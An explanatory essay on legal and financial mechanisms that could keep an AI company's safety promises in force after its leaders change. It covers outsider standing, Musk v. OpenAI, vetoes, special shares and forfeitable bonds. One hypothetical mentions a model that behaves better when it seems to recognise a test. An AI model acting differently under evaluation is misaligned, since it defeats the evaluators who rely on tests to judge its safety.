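# How outside incentives could keep an AI company's safety commitment in force after its leaders change

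## Why a safety promise can lapse when a company's leaders change

Several companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have promised to put safety before profit. A safety commitment is a company's stated promise to limit, delay or stop the development or release of an AI system when the risk is too high. Founders usually make the promise, often sincerely and often before the company has much to lose by it, but other people may have to keep it. A successor is whoever holds power in the company after the people who made the promise, or those same people once they have changed their minds.

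Writing in 2024 about Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, legal scholar Roberto Tallarita said a solution would have to keep the commitment credible and enforceable after the original decision makers have left or changed their minds. He acknowledged that the problem may have no solution. The proposed answers mostly rely on outsiders, meaning people or bodies that management neither employs nor can dismiss. They aim to give these outsiders both the power to hold later leaders to the promise and a reason to use it.

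Few companies have tried to make a commitment outlast their leaders. The main cases are OpenAI, its rival Anthropic, and Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker that kept an independent board after Unilever bought it. Conclusions drawn from so few companies are tentative.

### Three ways the promise fails

The simplest reason a safety promise can lapse is that the leaders who made it are replaced. Founders retire, sell their shares or lose a dispute with their own board. This can happen quickly. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) recounts how OpenAI changed its chief executive three times in under a week in November 2023 and ended with a largely new board. More often, replacement happens slowly as the company raises money. Investors in a start-up normally ask for seats on the board, and with enough seats they can hire and fire senior managers. Fan and Nguyen cite NetScaler,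 a start-up in which one venture capital firm came to own 60% while the founder ended up with 3%. Investors who buy in on those terms did not make the founder's promise and may know little about it.

Leaders can also change their minds while still in their jobs. They may decide that the danger is smaller than they had feared, or that holding back only helps a less careful rival. They may also have grown used to the money. Outsiders will struggle to tell an honest reassessment from a convenient one, so an arrangement strict enough to block the convenient one will often block the honest one too.

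A promise can also lapse when neither the leaders nor their beliefs change, because keeping it becomes more expensive. Anthropic, founded in 2021, had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). It plans to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips in the coming years, according to the newspaper's *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). A delayed release costs a company with bills of that size far more than it costs a young research laboratory.

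### Time inconsistency

A leader may abandon the original plan even if their goals never change and they foresaw the rising cost. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed why in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. They imagined a government with a fixed goal that everyone shares, and citizens who act today on what they expect the government to do tomorrow. At each date, the government chooses the best action from that point on, taking what citizens have already done as given. It therefore ignores how citizens' expectations of its decision shaped their earlier actions. The result is worse, judged by the government's own goal, than it could have achieved by fixing a plan at the start and following it. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that was best when someone made it is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

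Their best-known example is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there, but once houses are built, it makes sense to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build, and the government then protects them. Patents pose the reverse problem. Once an invention exists, society gains most by letting everybody copy it, but if inventors had expected that, many would not have invented anything.

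Suppose an AI company's founders promise to hold back any model that fails a certain safety test. Because of the promise, researchers who worry about the risks join the company, donors and early investors fund it, and lawmakers decide they can wait. Three years later, a model fails the test. By then, the researchers have done their work and the company has spent the money. The company has already gained most of what the promise could bring it, but holding the model back would immediately cost it revenue. A leader who shares the founders' values but considers only future consequences therefore has less reason to hold the model back than the founders had when they made the promise.

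The analogy is inexact because a company that breaks its word also loses trust that it may need later, for hiring or for dealing with regulators. The prospect of that loss restrains the company somewhat, depending on whether people would notice the breach. Researchers and donors who foresee the release will also give the promise less weight from the start, so sincere founders have a selfish reason to want their successors bound by it.

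Kydland and Prescott noted that policymakers need not be "stupid or evil", or short-sighted, for time inconsistency to arise. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, found this surprising because the problem arises even among households with identical tastes, without a greedy despot or citizens with conflicting aims. Choosing successors who share the founders' values therefore helps an AI company when its leaders are replaced, but does not address time inconsistency.

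The two economists proposed that policymakers follow rules rather than use their discretion. They wanted the rules to be simple, so that everyone can see when a policymaker breaks them, and slow to change except in emergencies. For instance, they suggested that Congress legislate rules for monetary and fiscal policy that take effect only after two years. As the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains, if people believe the government will refuse to help after a flood, they won't build in the flood plain and so won't need relief later.

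### What a written promise leaves out

One weakness of rules is that people have to write them before knowing what they will apply to. The economist Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel prize for work on this problem, writes in *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017) that actual contracts are "poorly worded, ambiguous, and leave out important things". Economists call such contracts incomplete. Hart calls the power to decide matters the contract leaves out the "residual control right".

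He illustrates it with a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for pure coal. Coal can contain many impurities, and the parties cannot list them all. Ten years later, the one that matters turns out to be ash. High-ash coal is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn, and the contract may allow the mine to supply it. The plant has no other mine nearby, so it must pay whatever the mine asks for low-ash coal. If the plant had bought the mine at the outset, it could have ordered the mine to supply low-ash coal.

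Release decisions can also depend on who leads the company. A company might promise in writing not to release a model posing "serious risk" until it has "adequate safeguards". Suppose a new model passes every test the founders had in mind, but evaluators report that it behaves better when it seems to recognise a test, and that the safeguards work well in English and poorly in several other languages. Meanwhile, a competitor has released a similar model. The company's leaders must now judge whether the risk is serious and the safeguards are adequate, so the promise is only about as reliable as their judgement. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a new model after it did poorly in safety evaluations, the Los Angeles Times reported. Management chose to do so, and different managers could have interpreted the same results differently.

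The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole have challenged the foundations of Hart's theory. According to an article on VoxEU, their argument led Hart to turn away from residual control rights in nearly all of his recent work. But lawyers observed long before economists did that real contracts have gaps, and the challenge does little to weaken that practical observation.

### The legal terms

A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act loyally and carefully on behalf of someone else, or for a purpose. Directors of an ordinary company owe it to the company and its stockholders. Standing is the legal right to bring a particular claim before a court. The people who most want to enforce a director's duty often lack standing to do so.

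The gap is wide in a nonprofit, which may earn money but may not distribute profits to owners. Its directors owe their duty to its mission, and Tallarita points out that usually only a state attorney general can sue them over it.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that October to sell shares to the public, gives this benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. The duty to balance these interests leaves directors a lot of discretion, since a board that weighs the public benefit and then chooses revenue may well have complied. The Los Angeles Times noted that the company also warned investors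 it could not assure them that it would achieve its purpose.

A purpose trust serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, the beneficiaries can sue a careless trustee. Because a purpose trust has no beneficiaries, its founders need to decide who may complain if the trustees neglect the purpose.

A special share carries particular control rights, such as a veto or the power to elect directors, whatever its economic value. Under the plan in its filing, Anthropic will issue a single such share to a company owned by its seven founders. The share has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. A separate class of special stock lets a trust elect most of the directors. If fewer than three founders remain in the founders' company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' share lapses without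 payment, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

### When breaking the promise pays

Suppose a successor cares only about gain. This is harsher than most real people deserve, but a safeguard that works only on the conscientious adds little to their conscience. Such a successor keeps the promise when

G < s × p × L

Here G is the gain from breaking the promise, L is the penalty, p is the chance that someone detects the breach, pursues it and secures the penalty, and s is the chance that the arrangement is still in force by then. The right-hand side is the expected penalty, and the inequality is the compliance condition.

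In an invented example, an early release is worth $2 billion, the penalty is $10 billion and p is 0.3. If the arrangement has a 90% chance of surviving, the expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.3 × $10 billion, or $2.7 billion, and the successor keeps the promise. If the arrangement becomes easier to undo and its chance of surviving drops to 50%, the expected penalty falls to $1.5 billion and the successor releases early, even though the size of the penalty and the quality of the monitoring haven't changed. The tipping point is a two-in-three chance of survival.

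Because the terms multiply, a large penalty cannot make up for weakness in the other terms. The figure of 0.3 for p already assumes a fair amount of vigilance, since it is roughly the result when detection, pursuit and a successful claim each have a two-in-three chance. Higher stakes raise the other side of the inequality, so if the release is worth $3 billion, the promise fails even at 90%. The successor also partly controls s, because a management that can persuade stockholders to amend the promise does not need to break it.

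The condition makes the simplifying assumption that the same person receives the gain and bears the penalty, but a company may pay the fine after the executive who chose to release the model has left with a bonus. A company also cannot pay more than it has, so L is capped, and the harm from a dangerous model could exceed that cap. In a real case, outsiders could only guess at any of the four quantities.

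### Penalties and control rights

A penalty leaves the decision with the successor but makes one option less attractive, while a control right gives someone else the decision or a veto over it. In Hart's example, a fine for impure coal would be a penalty, and buying the mine would secure a control right.

Penalties and control rights are each weak where the other is strong. A penalty needs a trigger, the event that brings a right or a penalty into effect, and a court or arbitrator must be able to tell whether it has occurred. The contract must therefore define the trigger precisely, which is difficult. A fine for releasing a model with "inadequate safeguards" could lead to years of argument over what "inadequate" means. A control right covers situations that nobody foresaw, because its holder can look at the evaluation results and decide. But its effectiveness depends heavily on who the holder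 is, what that person knows, and why that person would refuse a profitable release. A control right also weakens the incentives of the people who lose control. In Hart's account, a mine manager who needs the owner's permission for every new idea has less reason to come up with any.

Control of a company is less useful when its staff are hard to replace. Hart observes that buying a coal mine would achieve little if only the present manager could run it, because she could still demand a huge pay rise for digging better coal. The overseers of an AI company face much the same difficulty if its researchers could leave together for a competitor.

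Some arrangements combine the two by transferring control when a specified event occurs. Hart cites a study by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg of venture capital contracts, in which investors may gain control of the board if earnings or net worth drop below a set level, even if no one has broken a promise. An AI company could similarly let an outside body decide whether to release a model that scores above some threshold on a test of dangerous abilities. However, evaluators of AI systems have no measure of danger as settled as the definition of earnings, which accountants have had a long time to agree on.

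### Six positions

People who accept the problem disagree about what to rely on:

- Give outsiders a legal right to enforce the commitment and a reason to use it, since a duty that nobody can bring to court depends on the goodwill of the people who owe it.
- Put money at stake, for example through a forfeitable bond, which is money that a company sets aside in advance and loses if it breaks a stated promise.
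- Appoint guardians, people or bodies with the power to put the mission before investors' wishes, and make sure they have no financial interest in the outcome.
- Let a large majority of stockholders remove those guardians or change their powers, an arrangement known as an investor override, because guardians can be wrong and investors may refuse to fund a company that gives them no remedy.
- Leave enforcement to the state, which can compel a company to disclose information and whose powers no board can vote away.
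- Keep safety commitments open to revision, because founders who wrote them early may have misjudged the risks, and a company that cannot correct its rules may do harm by obeying them.

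## The case for giving outsiders a legal right to enforce

Founders who want to protect a social purpose usually begin by shielding the board from investors. OpenAI put a nonprofit in control, and Anthropic let a trust choose directors. DeepMind agreed to be sold to Google in 2014 on the condition that an independent ethics board would oversee its most ambitious work. Tallarita agrees with the founders that nobody can enforce a social purpose in an ordinary company. But a board shielded from investors may be accountable to no one, and he asks who would then stop it from straying from its purpose.

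A detailed contract could limit the board's freedom. Tallarita suggests that a donor might forbid the company to sell or license assets to for-profit firms, or to grant its executives stock options. But the contract would still have the gaps that Hart described, since it could not settle in advance who should be chief executive or when to fire her. Tallarita also argues that a company with too many fixed constraints could not compete, and that some of them might be legally invalid. The directors therefore need a lot of discretion, and outsiders can hardly judge their character.

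He concludes that AI companies should put their present and future directors under outside pressure by giving outsiders powers they can use and strong incentives to use them. He also wants these companies to disclose as much as listed companies do, including executive pay, major contracts and dealings with related parties. Musk had little public information when he first sued OpenAI and had to guess at the rest.

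Tallarita takes the idea from James Madison, who wrote in *Federalist 51* (1788), a defense of the proposed United States constitution, that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". Madison wanted the members of each branch of government to have both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the other branches. A senator who protects the Senate's powers also protects his own, but an outsider who delays a dangerous AI model gains nothing comparable. The company's founders would have to create that motive. Tallarita calls for experiments but does not name an instrument that would create it.

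Fried and Reiter (2026) argue in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that a company can design incentives that lead people to pursue profit, but cannot do the same for benefiting society because that goal is too open-ended. They are writing about guardians, but the same difficulty arises with outsiders whom a company rewards for enforcing its mission, which is a reason to think the experiments will be hard. Founders could reward outsiders for enforcing something narrower, such as a promise to publish test results before each release. That would be easier to police but would leave much of the mission unprotected.

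### England after 1688

*Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), by Douglass North and Barry Weingast, describes how England's government came to keep its promises to lenders. The Stuart kings borrowed from merchants and landowners, then delayed repayment or forced their subjects to lend more. In 1672 Charles II suspended most payments on his debts. Lenders could do little about it, partly because the king could dismiss judges. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown depended on Parliament for taxes, and judges became harder to remove. Many lenders sat in Parliament or had allies there, so the people who would lose from a default could help block it.

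North and Weingast reported that government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The government paid 14% interest on long-term loans in the early 1690s and 3% by the 1730s. North and Weingast inferred that lenders lent more, and eventually on easier terms, because they now expected to be repaid.

Other historians doubt that the constitutional changes explain so much. Gregory Clark, in *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth* (1996), examined returns on land and other private assets and found no break around 1688. That is weaker evidence against the claim about public debt, since lenders could trust the government more even if landowners felt no safer. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh challenged the claim more directly in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt* (2006), finding that the government's borrowing costs stayed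 high and unstable for decades after the revolution and that wars affected them more than reforms did. David Stasavage argued in *Partisan Politics and Public Debt* (2007) that the government's credibility depended on whether the Whig party, which had close ties to the lenders, held power.

If Stasavage is right, formal rights helped most when the people with something to lose also had political power. The lenders' claim was also simpler than a safety claim. The government owed them a particular sum on a particular date, and a lender who enforced the debt got the money.

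### What the right would have to specify

Suppose an AI company promises not to release any model that scores above a set threshold on a test of dangerous abilities until a named laboratory has approved its safeguards. The founders first need to choose who will have the legal right to enforce that promise. A university or a safety charity has less to gain from the company's revenue than an investor does, but may be reluctant to sue. Naming several holders makes it less likely that all of them will lose interest, but it also leads to more weak claims.

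The right should take effect early, perhaps when the company schedules a release without the laboratory's approval. A court could order a company to withdraw a model that runs on the company's own computers, but nobody can recall the copies once the company has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work). The holder of the right also has to know that the model exceeded the threshold. Since the company runs the tests, it would have to promise to give the holder the results, perhaps in confidence and 30 days before release.

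A charity that loses no money from an early release could probably recover only token damages, so it needs an injunction, a court order that stops the release. It also needs money for lawyers, because in the United States each side normally pays its own legal costs even if it wins. The company could pay for enforcement in advance by putting money into a fund that management cannot draw on.

Finally, the founders must decide who may amend the right. If the board can do so alone, a successor who wants to break the promise could delete the right first. Requiring the holder's consent prevents that, but lets the holder demand money or favours for agreeing to a sensible change. In the compliance condition, this choice mainly affects s, the chance that the arrangement survives, while the founders' other choices mainly affect p, the chance that a breach leads to a penalty.

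### Contracts and permission to sue

Contract law offers a fairly direct way to give outsiders a right to enforce a commitment. Two parties can make a contract that benefits someone else, called a third-party beneficiary, and American courts will generally let the beneficiary sue if the parties intended that. An AI company could put its safety commitment in a contract with an early investor and name a safety charity as the beneficiary. Ben & Jerry's independent directors, whose powers come from the terms of the company's sale to Unilever, have sued Unilever.

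The contract would have to name the charity or describe it closely. Courts distinguish beneficiaries the parties meant to protect from people who happen to gain, so a promise to benefit "humanity" would probably give no individual a claim. The parties can usually change the contract until the beneficiary has accepted it or relied on it, so an investor who later wants the model released could agree with the company to cancel the promise. The charity is safer if it signs the contract, or if the contract requires its consent to any change.

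Enforcing a nonprofit's promise is usually the state attorney general's job, but California's attorney general can let a private person, called a relator, sue on the public's behalf. The relator normally pays for the suit, while the attorney general keeps control of it. This could ease the staff shortage that Tallarita sees as the main weakness of public enforcement, but the attorney general can refuse permission for political reasons or because the office has other plans for the company. When Musk sued OpenAI, California's attorney general declined to join him.

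### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk relied on his position as a donor. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers set out the history in her January 2026 ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). Musk helped to found OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015 and had given it about $38 million by 2020. By 2017 the founders had realised they would need far more capital than donors could provide. Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, while his colleagues seemed to favour a for-profit affiliate. In September 2017 Musk told them he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to remaining a nonprofit. Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

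Greg Brockman, another founder, was less sure in private. In November 2017 he wrote in his personal files that if they switched to a for-profit form three months after saying they were committed to the nonprofit, "then it was a lie". Musk left the board in February 2018. A year later OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary that would cap investors' returns, then transferred all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property to the subsidiary. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and another $10 billion in 2023.

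Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024 and filed a new suit in federal court that August. He argued that his gifts to OpenAI had created a charitable trust, which legally requires the recipient to use the money for a stated charitable purpose. He said OpenAI had broken the trust by becoming in effect a for-profit company that kept its technology closed.

In March 2025 Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's planned conversion while the case continued. She wrote that whether a trust existed was a "toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She indicated that she would be inclined to stop the conversion if the gifts had created a trust, but that otherwise Musk would lack standing (Fortune, 2025). In May OpenAI dropped its plan to free the business from the nonprofit's control, and in October, seven months before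 the verdict, it completed a different restructuring.

#### Who could sue

In her January 2026 ruling, Gonzalez Rogers rejected OpenAI's argument that a donor has no right to enforce a charitable trust. Until 1964 only the attorney general could enforce such a trust in California, but that year the state's supreme court extended the right to people with a "special interest" in it. In 2005 a California appeals court let a foundation sue over its gift for a professorship in heart and lung surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles, after the university failed to appoint a qualified person. Gonzalez Rogers also relied on the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, an influential summary of American trust law, which lists the person who created a charitable trust among those who may enforce it.

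OpenAI also argued that Musk could not sue because he had given most of the money through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction and may recommend where the money goes, but no longer owns it. Gonzalez Rogers held that Musk could still sue because the intermediaries had passed on the money as he advised. She reasoned that a ruling for OpenAI on this point would make many charitable trusts much harder to enforce.

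But standing to sue did not prove that a trust existed. A gift to a charity can create one only if it is for a specific purpose, rather than the charity's general purposes. Musk said he had given his money on two conditions, that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and that it make its technology open source. Michigan Public (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyer told the jury the money came with no conditions. The judge had found enough evidence on each side to require a trial.

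#### How the case ended

Particle.news' *Musk v. OpenAI Heads to Trial After Judge Narrows Case* reported that Musk dropped his fraud claims before the trial. He kept his claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit at someone else's expense without a good legal reason). He also accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI breach the trust. If he had won, OpenAI and Microsoft might have had to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, according to Michigan Public. Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and dismantle the for-profit business.

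On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. He had three years to bring the trust claim, and the jury found that he knew about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, three years before he filed the federal suit (Swift and Miller, 2026, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*). According to the Daily Journal, Musk had argued that the breach was incomplete, or at least unknown to him, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the caps on profit. OpenAI replied that the for-profit company had existed since 2019.

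The verdict was advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge. She adopted the verdict in an order of 20 May, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language review of the case. Under the verdict form, jurors had to skip the remaining questions once they found that a claim had been filed too late, so no one decided whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether OpenAI had broken it, or whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI do so.

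Musk asked for a separate final judgment on these claims so that he could appeal at once. Mondaq reported that by August 2026 the judge had not ruled on the request and Musk had not appealed. His claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had restricted competition were still pending, as were OpenAI's counterclaims. The judge had appointed a mediator to help settle the whole dispute.

#### What the case means for outside enforcers

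Gonzalez Rogers's ruling on standing gives future donors a useful argument, but it comes from a single trial judge and binds no other court. The time limit for suing is a more general problem. Musk said OpenAI had changed so gradually that he could not have understood the full extent until 2023. When a company moves away from its mission in small steps, an outsider may have too little evidence of a breach to sue after the first step, then run out of time while waiting for clear evidence. A written right could reduce this problem by requiring the company to notify the holder of each major change, and by treating each prohibited release as a new breach.

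Musk also had the kind of ambition that Madison wanted to harness. He founded a competing company, xAI, in 2023, and OpenAI's lead lawyer called the lawsuit an attempt to sabotage a competitor, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. OpenAI argued that Musk had tried to hire away its employees to build a rival business, but the jury never considered this, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Rivals make strong enforcers because they know the industry and can afford long lawsuits. But they gain from delaying a competitor's model whether it is safe or dangerous. A rival could also drop a claim about the mission in return for a commercial concession.

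The promise in dispute was only loosely related to safety. The two terms Musk alleged concerned nonprofit status and open-source technology, and the judge ruled that discussion of AI's threat to human existence was outside the trial's scope. A company could honour both terms and still release a dangerous model, and publishing its technology could make the danger harder to contain. A donor who cares about safety would need to write safety conditions into the gift.

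Brockman's private notes became public because the lawsuit obliged OpenAI to hand over documents. A right to sue can therefore be useful even to outsiders who lose, provided their claim survives until the company has to produce documents.

### Vetoes and special shares

A holder with a veto has a simpler task because it can withhold consent before a release without proving in court that the company broke a promise. Delaware corporate law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, complicates this solution because it leaves management to a company's board unless the law itself or the company's charter, its founding document, provides otherwise.

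In 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery considered how much of a board's authority a company can give away by contract, in a case about the investment bank Moelis & Company. The bank had agreed by contract to get its founder's consent before taking 18 kinds of action, which covered much of what a board does. A pension fund that owned shares sued, and the court held the consent requirements invalid because they took too much authority from the board and were in a private contract instead of the charter. Delaware's legislature responded within months by adding section 122(18) to the state's corporate law. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the ruling because the pension fund had sued too late, without resolving whether the founder's veto was valid under the older law.

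Section 122(18) lets a company agree with current or prospective stockholders that it will not take certain actions without approval. A safety charity that owns no shares and plans to buy none cannot use the section to make such a contract. But the approval may come from "persons or bodies", and the wording does not plainly require them to own stock, so a founder who holds shares could sign the contract and name the charity as the body that must approve. The founder and the company could later agree to cancel the contract, though, and the charity might have no right to object. The charity would do better to acquire a share and sign the contract itself.

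A special share gives the veto a firmer basis, because the charter creates it and the holder is a stockholder. Fan and Nguyen note that start-up investors often have similar rights through their preferred shares, which let them veto certain major decisions. A company could issue one share to a safety body and require that body's consent to release any model above the danger threshold. Delaware law generally lets the holders of a class of shares vote separately on charter amendments that would harm their particular rights, so other stockholders could not vote the veto away on their own. A merger might still extinguish the share unless the charter also gives its holder a vote on mergers.

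The safety body could still be too timid to refuse a release, or could refuse so often that the company fell behind less careful rivals. With a special share, the share's holder, rather than the company's directors, needs a motive to enforce the commitment.

### Suits by stockholders

Delaware's PBC statute already gives some stockholders a right to sue over the mission. Under section 367, stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can enforce the directors' balancing duty in section 365. In a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less.

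In an unlisted company worth $500 billion, the required 2% of the shares would cost $10 billion. Only large investors, founders or well-organised groups of employees could meet that threshold, and most of them would profit from an early release. After a listing, $2 million in shares would be enough. Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public would therefore make it much easier for a safety charity to qualify, although the charity might need to have owned its shares at the time of the disputed decision.

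Such a charity could still expect to lose in most cases. The statute protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in the matter, and did not make a choice that no person of sound judgement would approve. Directors owe no duty to members of the public merely because the public benefit affects them, so someone harmed by the release could not use the statute to sue. Even a successful stockholder might get only a court order, because many Delaware companies' charters spare directors from paying damages for honest mistakes. Stockholders seem to have used the right very rarely.

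Securities-fraud class actions give outsiders a stronger financial incentive. Suppose a listed company tells investors that it never releases a model without an independent safety review, then skips the review for its newest model. A newspaper reveals this, and the share price falls by 10%. People who bought shares at the inflated price can sue together. Their lawyers take a percentage of any settlement, so they have a reason to look for false statements and to finance the case themselves.

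These suits punish deception, so a company can abandon its commitment without committing fraud if it openly announces the end of its safety reviews. Investors must also have lost money. If the share price rises because they welcome the early release, they have no loss to claim, however much danger the model creates for everyone else. When a suit succeeds, the money goes to investors, and much of it may come from the company itself, at the expense of its current stockholders.

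The wording of a promise also affects how easily outsiders can enforce it. Goldman Sachs stockholders sued the bank over general statements about its integrity and its handling of conflicts of interest. In 2021 the US Supreme Court told the lower courts to consider how generic the statements were when judging whether they had affected the share price, and in 2023 an appeals court ruled that the stockholders could not proceed as a class. An AI company's lawyers can respond by replacing "we will not release a model without an independent review" with "we take safety seriously". They can also add warnings, much as Anthropic has told investors that it cannot assure them it will achieve its public benefit. These changes lower the company's risk from a fraud suit and leave outsiders with a weaker promise to enforce by any other route.

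## The case for putting money at stake

An outsider who sues over a broken promise has to find the breach, pay lawyers and win, and the company usually loses nothing until the case ends. A company can instead hand over something valuable when it makes the promise, on terms that return it only if the company keeps its word.

Rulers once secured treaties in much this way, by exchanging hostages. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) applied the idea to trade between companies. Suppose a supplier can make a product cheaply if it buys specialised equipment that is worth little for any other use. The supplier hesitates because the buyer might cancel the order after the equipment is in place. If the buyer first posts a bond that it forfeits by cancelling, the supplier can trust the order and charge a lower price. An AI company's early researchers and donors are in the supplier's position because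 they cannot take back what they have given.

Hostages create a new risk, because the holder may prefer to keep them. Williamson suggested that a king who loves two daughters equally should offer the less beautiful one, since her captor will be less tempted to keep her. The best hostage is worth a lot to the giver but little to the holder. The holder must also be willing to act after a breach, so a holder who would overlook a breach for a fee gives little security.

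It also matters whose money is at stake. Suppose a founder pledges to give $1 billion of her own shares to charity if the company ever releases a model that has failed its safety test. The pledge restrains her while she runs the company, but after she leaves, her successor can release the model at her expense. A pledge by the company outlasts her, because a company still owes its debts after it changes its chief executive. The company can also bind later leaders personally by writing the same forfeiture into the contract of every future chief executive. But the board normally negotiates that contract and could leave the forfeiture out unless the charter or an agreement with an outsider requires it.

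### Forfeitable bonds

The company sets up a forfeitable bond by paying money into an escrow account, where an independent agent holds it under written instructions. The instructions specify what event would make the company forfeit the money, who decides whether that event has happened, and who then receives it.

Suppose a company promises to delay a new model's release for 60 days whenever a test finds a dangerous ability above a set threshold, so that outside evaluators can examine the model. Releasing the model sooner would trigger the penalty. Anyone can see when the company releases a model, but the arbitrators who rule on a breach would also need the test results. A body outside the company's control should appoint the arbitrators.

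In this invented example, the company has revenue of $60 billion a year and loses a fifth of its revenue during a halt. It takes in about $9.9 billion in 60 days, so a 60-day halt costs it about $1.97 billion. If there is a 0.3 chance that outsiders prove the breach and collect, and a 0.9 chance that the arrangement survives, the compliance condition requires a penalty of more than $1.97 billion ÷ (0.3 × 0.9), or about $7.3 billion.

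A $7.3 billion bond is about 12% of a year's revenue. If the company borrows at 8% and the escrow account earns 4%, holding the bond costs about $290 million a year. Better monitoring would allow a smaller bond, since raising the chance of collecting from 0.3 to 0.6 halves the sum needed. But a 180-day halt would require a bond of about $22 billion on the same assumptions. The bond also has to grow with the company. If revenue doubles, the halt costs twice as much and $7.3 billion no longer deters a breach. The escrow instructions could set the bond as a share of revenue and treat a failure to top it up as a breach.

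The recipient should have no say in whether a breach occurred, because a rival or a law firm that stood to collect $7.3 billion would look very hard for one. The company's charitable foundation would be a poor choice, since the money would stay within the same group. A medical charity with no connection to AI might suit, although it would lack the knowledge to monitor the company and have little inclination to do so.

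### Debt that costs more after a breach

AI companies seem never to have posted such bonds over safety, and the nearest working example comes from corporate debt. In a sustainability-linked bond, a company borrows money for any purpose and promises investors a measurable improvement, most often a cut in greenhouse gas emissions, by a set date. If it misses the target, it usually pays a higher interest rate until the bond matures. The company owes the extra interest even if its leaders have changed since it made the promise.

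*Pricing of sustainability-linked bonds* (Feldhütter, Halskov and Krebbers, 2024) counts 722 of these bonds, worth $273 billion, issued between 2018 and March 2024. The penalties were small. For 52% of the 427 bonds with a simple increase in interest, the increase was 25 basis points (0.25 percentage points). The food company General Mills borrowed $500 million on those terms in 2021, so missing its emissions target would cost it $1.25 million a year. Even with the penalty on a related loan, the total would be 0.52% of its annual interest bill.

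BloombergNEF's *Sustainability-Linked Bonds Have Long Road to Drive Impact* found the same average penalty, an increase of 25 basis points, among the largest bonds. Some issuers had capped the penalty or did not have to start paying it until years after the target date. A borrower may also be able to avoid the penalty by repaying the bond early.

*The Economics of Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Berrada, Engelhardt and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2020 bond in which the Italian energy company Enel promised that renewable sources would make up 60% of its generating capacity by 2022. Enel reached 63%. But in April 2024 it had to pay an extra 25 basis points of interest on ten bonds because it had missed its emissions targets. Feldhütter and colleagues put the cost at €25 million, or 0.44% of Enel's interest expenses.

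#### Easy targets

Feldhütter and colleagues also estimated how demanding the targets were. They projected companies' published figures, such as past emissions, forward under different assumptions about future effort. On average, companies had a 14% to 39% chance of missing their targets. The 39% figure assumes that a company continues as before, so most companies could expect to succeed without trying harder. An AI company could set a similarly easy target by choosing a danger threshold that it expects no model to reach for years.

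#### Whether the bonds changed behaviour

Berrada and colleagues nevertheless found a large change in companies that issued these bonds. They compared the issuers' carbon intensity (emissions divided by revenue) with that of other companies, before and after the bonds came out. The issuers' intensity fell about seven percentage points a year faster after they issued the bonds, while the average rate of decline was about 6%.

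The penalties are small, so it is hard to attribute the fall in carbon intensity to them alone. Managers may have feared the embarrassment of a public failure, or companies may have already planned to cut emissions when they issued the bonds. Carbon intensity also falls if revenue rises while emissions stay the same. Feldhütter and colleagues think it unlikely that the penalties alone materially affect companies' move to a greener economy.

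The theoretical model in Berrada and colleagues' paper shows when a penalty would be large enough. With the symbols changed to avoid confusion with the compliance condition, a manager makes the effort if

L × (q₁ − q₀) ÷ (1 + r) > C

Here L is the penalty, q₁ and q₀ are the chances of meeting the target with and without the effort, r is the interest rate over the period, and C is the cost of the effort. A penalty motivates a company only to the extent that good conduct makes it less likely to pay. If arbitrators in the AI example wrongly found a breach 5% of the time when the company had kept its promise, good conduct would reduce the chance of paying by 25 percentage points instead of 30, and the necessary bond would rise from $7.3 billion to about $8.8 billion.

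#### Who gains from a missed target

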